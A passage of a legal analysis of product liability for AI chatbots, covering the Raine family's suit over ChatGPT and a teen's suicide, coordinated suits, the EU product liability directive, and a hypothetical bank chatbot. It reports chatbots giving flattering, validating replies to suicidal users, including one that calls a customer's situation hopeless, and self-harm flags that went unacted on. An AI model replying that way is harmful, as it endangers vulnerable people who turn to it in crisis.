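| The replies used human-like language, such as "I'm here for you" | Tuned model, possibly with the system prompt |
| OpenAI's behaviour rules required refusing self-harm requests but also assuming "best intentions" | Tuned model, as far as OpenAI used the rules in training |
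| Memory stored personal details and drew on them in later replies | ChatGPT feature |
| Nothing ended the conversations, although OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm | ChatGPT feature |
| There was no age verification and there were no parental controls | ChatGPT feature |
| OpenAI gave no adequate warning to users or parents | Marketing and interface |

The complaint variously calls the defective product ChatGPT, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-4o, and describes memory as a feature of GPT-4o. But memory is part of the software that ChatGPT adds around the model, so a company that used GPT-4o through the API for its own app didn't automatically get it. The company did get the tuned model's tendency to flatter, so a ruling that the model was defective would worry OpenAI's business customers much more than a ruling about memory.

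The Raines' allegations about moderation describe more than one possible fault. They say that 23 messages scored above 90% for self-harm and that nothing intervened. If so, the classifier worked and the fault was in how OpenAI's software used its results. They also say that Adam's last photograph, which showed preparations for his death, scored 0%. That would be a fault in the classifier itself. In both cases the model also wrote a reply, and a better-tuned model might have written a safer one.

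The Raines cite ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted books as evidence that a safer design was possible. That refusal may come from training, which would suggest that OpenAI could have tuned GPT-4o to refuse more firmly, or from a filter, which would suggest that the app could have stopped the conversation whatever the model wrote. The National Law Review notes that claims about alternative designs may fit language models poorly, because no programmer wrote the line that produced a particular reply. That difficulty mostly affects claims about the weights, since a rule that ends a chat after repeated self-harm flags is ordinary software written by programmers.

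One piece of the Raines' evidence probably concerns the wrong checkpoint. They quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing the update of 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam died. Earlier versions may have flattered him too, though the Raines need his chats or tests of those versions to prove it. Their test evidence is more relevant. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions, but 73.5% in longer conversations like Adam's.

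In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT and argued that he had broken its terms of service, TechSpot reported. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Metz reported for Bloomberg.

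The referrals help OpenAI defend against the claim that the tuned model encouraged suicide, although a referral doesn't cancel out a harmful reply later in the same chat. They help much less against the claim that the app should have ended the conversations. A hundred referrals could even support that claim, because they suggest that the danger was visible many times.

On 3 February 2026 a Superior Court of California judge combined the Raines' suit with 11 others for joint management (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused the cases until a new judge took over. Those who requested joint management argued that their cases involved the same product "and even version". That is true if "version" means GPT-4o, but OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT at least three times while Adam was using it, so two claimants may have talked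 to different checkpoints.

By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, though the proceedings are titled the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases".

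### The suit to stop the models

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

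The Raines also make a claim under California's unfair competition law, but most of the changes they ask for are to the app, including age verification, parental controls and automatically ending conversations about self-harm. One of their demands would affect the weights, since it calls for deleting models that were built from minors' conversations without suitable safeguards. The nonprofits object to training any new models, so no filter or warning in an app would satisfy them.

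The nonprofits' case is harder to prove in some ways than the Raines'. The Raines can point to a death, a set of messages and a product that already existed, while the nonprofits have to persuade a judge to act on a danger from unfinished models. California's unfair competition law also normally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The Raines cite Adam's monthly ChatGPT fee, but the nonprofits will need a loss of their own. Before this suit, lawyers had urged caution about such cases in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

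### The new EU product liability rules

EU Directive 2024/2853 includes software in its definition of a product, which settles much of the argument over whether software is a product or a service. Its recitals (introductory notes) mention AI systems and treat software as a product whether it runs on a device or through the cloud. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore probably fail in an EU product liability case.

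The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products. That could cause disputes over chatbots, because an app may have launched in 2025 and changed many times since. A substantial modification can make an old product count as a new one under the directive, so a claimant may need to know when the operator changed the model.

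A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and the loss of private data. Financial loss alone doesn't count. Information isn't a product, so a publisher isn't strictly liable for a wrong fact in an e-book. A chatbot's maker may argue that the chatbot's replies are only information, much as the defendants in *Garcia* argued that such replies were speech. The claimant's best response is that the defect lies in the software that produced the replies.

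The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer if the component made the product defective. Components can be intangible, so a set of weights very probably qualifies. The component's maker can escape liability by showing that the defect came from the finished product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then puts it on the market, becomes a manufacturer too. If product safety law defines a substantial modification, that definition applies. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and must create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or raise the risk. Unlike the one-third threshold under the AI Act, this test doesn't depend on compute, so a fine-tune that uses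 little compute but removes a model's refusals could raise the risk enough to make whoever releases the modified model liable.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing weights for free isn't always enough to qualify, because some open-weight licences restrict how people may use the model, so it may not count as open source. A company that charges for the software, or collects personal data in exchange for it, is normally acting commercially. It's less clear whether the exemption applies when a company gives away weights and makes its money by hosting the same model. A business that builds exempt software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

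### A bank's chatbot

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a tuned model. A software firm fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations and sells the result to a bank. In 2027 the bank launches a chatbot in the EU under its own name, with its own system prompt and filters. A customer with heavy debts tells the chatbot that she is thinking of suicide. It agrees that her situation is hopeless, then returns to her repayment schedule. She attempts suicide and survives with serious injuries.

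She can sue the bank first, which is probably the manufacturer because it presents the chatbot as its own. She has to show that the chatbot was unsafe, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. She doesn't have to show which layer the defect came from. The bank can't defend itself by blaming the software firm, but it can dispute causation by pointing to her debts and her earlier state of mind. The layer matters if she also sues the other companies or the bank tries to recover the money from them.

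If the defect was in the developer's original weights, an expert should be able to reproduce it by loading the published checkpoint with its proper chat template, sending it the same conversation many times without the bank's prompt, and counting the harmful replies. The customer would also have to show that the developer had supplied the weights commercially. If a university had released them as free software with no commercial purpose, she could recover only from the companies further along the supply chain. People may be entitled to expect a safe answer from a model released as an assistant, but hardly from a base model whose developer warned in the documentation that it only continues text.

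If the original checkpoint answers safely and the fine-tuned one doesn't, with everything else the same, the evidence points to the software firm. It would be liable as the maker of a defective component, and perhaps also as the manufacturer of a substantially modified one. A company that substantially modifies a product has a defence if the defect lies in a part that the modification didn't affect. This defence works well for a car with new brakes and an old faulty airbag but badly for a model, because the effects of fine-tuning can spread well beyond their target, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. The firm would need to show that the original model gave the same harmful reply.

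The fault might instead be in the bank's wrapper. Perhaps the system prompt told the model to keep every conversation on repayment and never refer customers elsewhere. The customer's expert would run the fine-tuned checkpoint with and without that instruction. If the harmful replies disappeared when the instruction was removed, the software firm could argue that the defect came from the bank's design. The firm could argue the same if the bank had switched off a self-harm filter that the firm had supplied and told the bank to use.

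If a hosting company had sent the conversation to the wrong model, the saved weights and prompt would both pass their tests, and the cause would appear only in the server logs. The host might then be liable as a component supplier, because the directive treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to work.

The harm could also result from two faults together, if the fine-tune weakened the model's response to a crisis and the bank's prompt made that weakness dangerous. If both companies are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can settle their shares between themselves.

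She probably has only a copy of the chat, so most of these tests depend on material the companies hold. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as prompts, logs and checkpoints. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she has shown that they are likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption, but this would be difficult for a bank that can't identify which checkpoint answered her.

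The same customer's case would be less certain in Florida. She would first have to argue that the chatbot was a product and that her claim concerned its design, not the ideas in its replies. Against the software firm, she could argue that the fine-tuned model was a defective component or that the firm had helped build it into the bank's app. The developer of the original weights might cite the judge's view in *Garcia* that publishing technology doesn't make a company a component supplier. But that part of the order concerned technology similar to Google's, while this chatbot would contain the developer's own weights, altered by fine-tuning.

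If the chatbot had only quoted the wrong mortgage rate and cost her money, the EU directive wouldn't help her. She would have to bring a claim under contract law, consumer law or negligence, most likely against the bank. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It did not have to decide whether the mistake came from the model or from the software around it.
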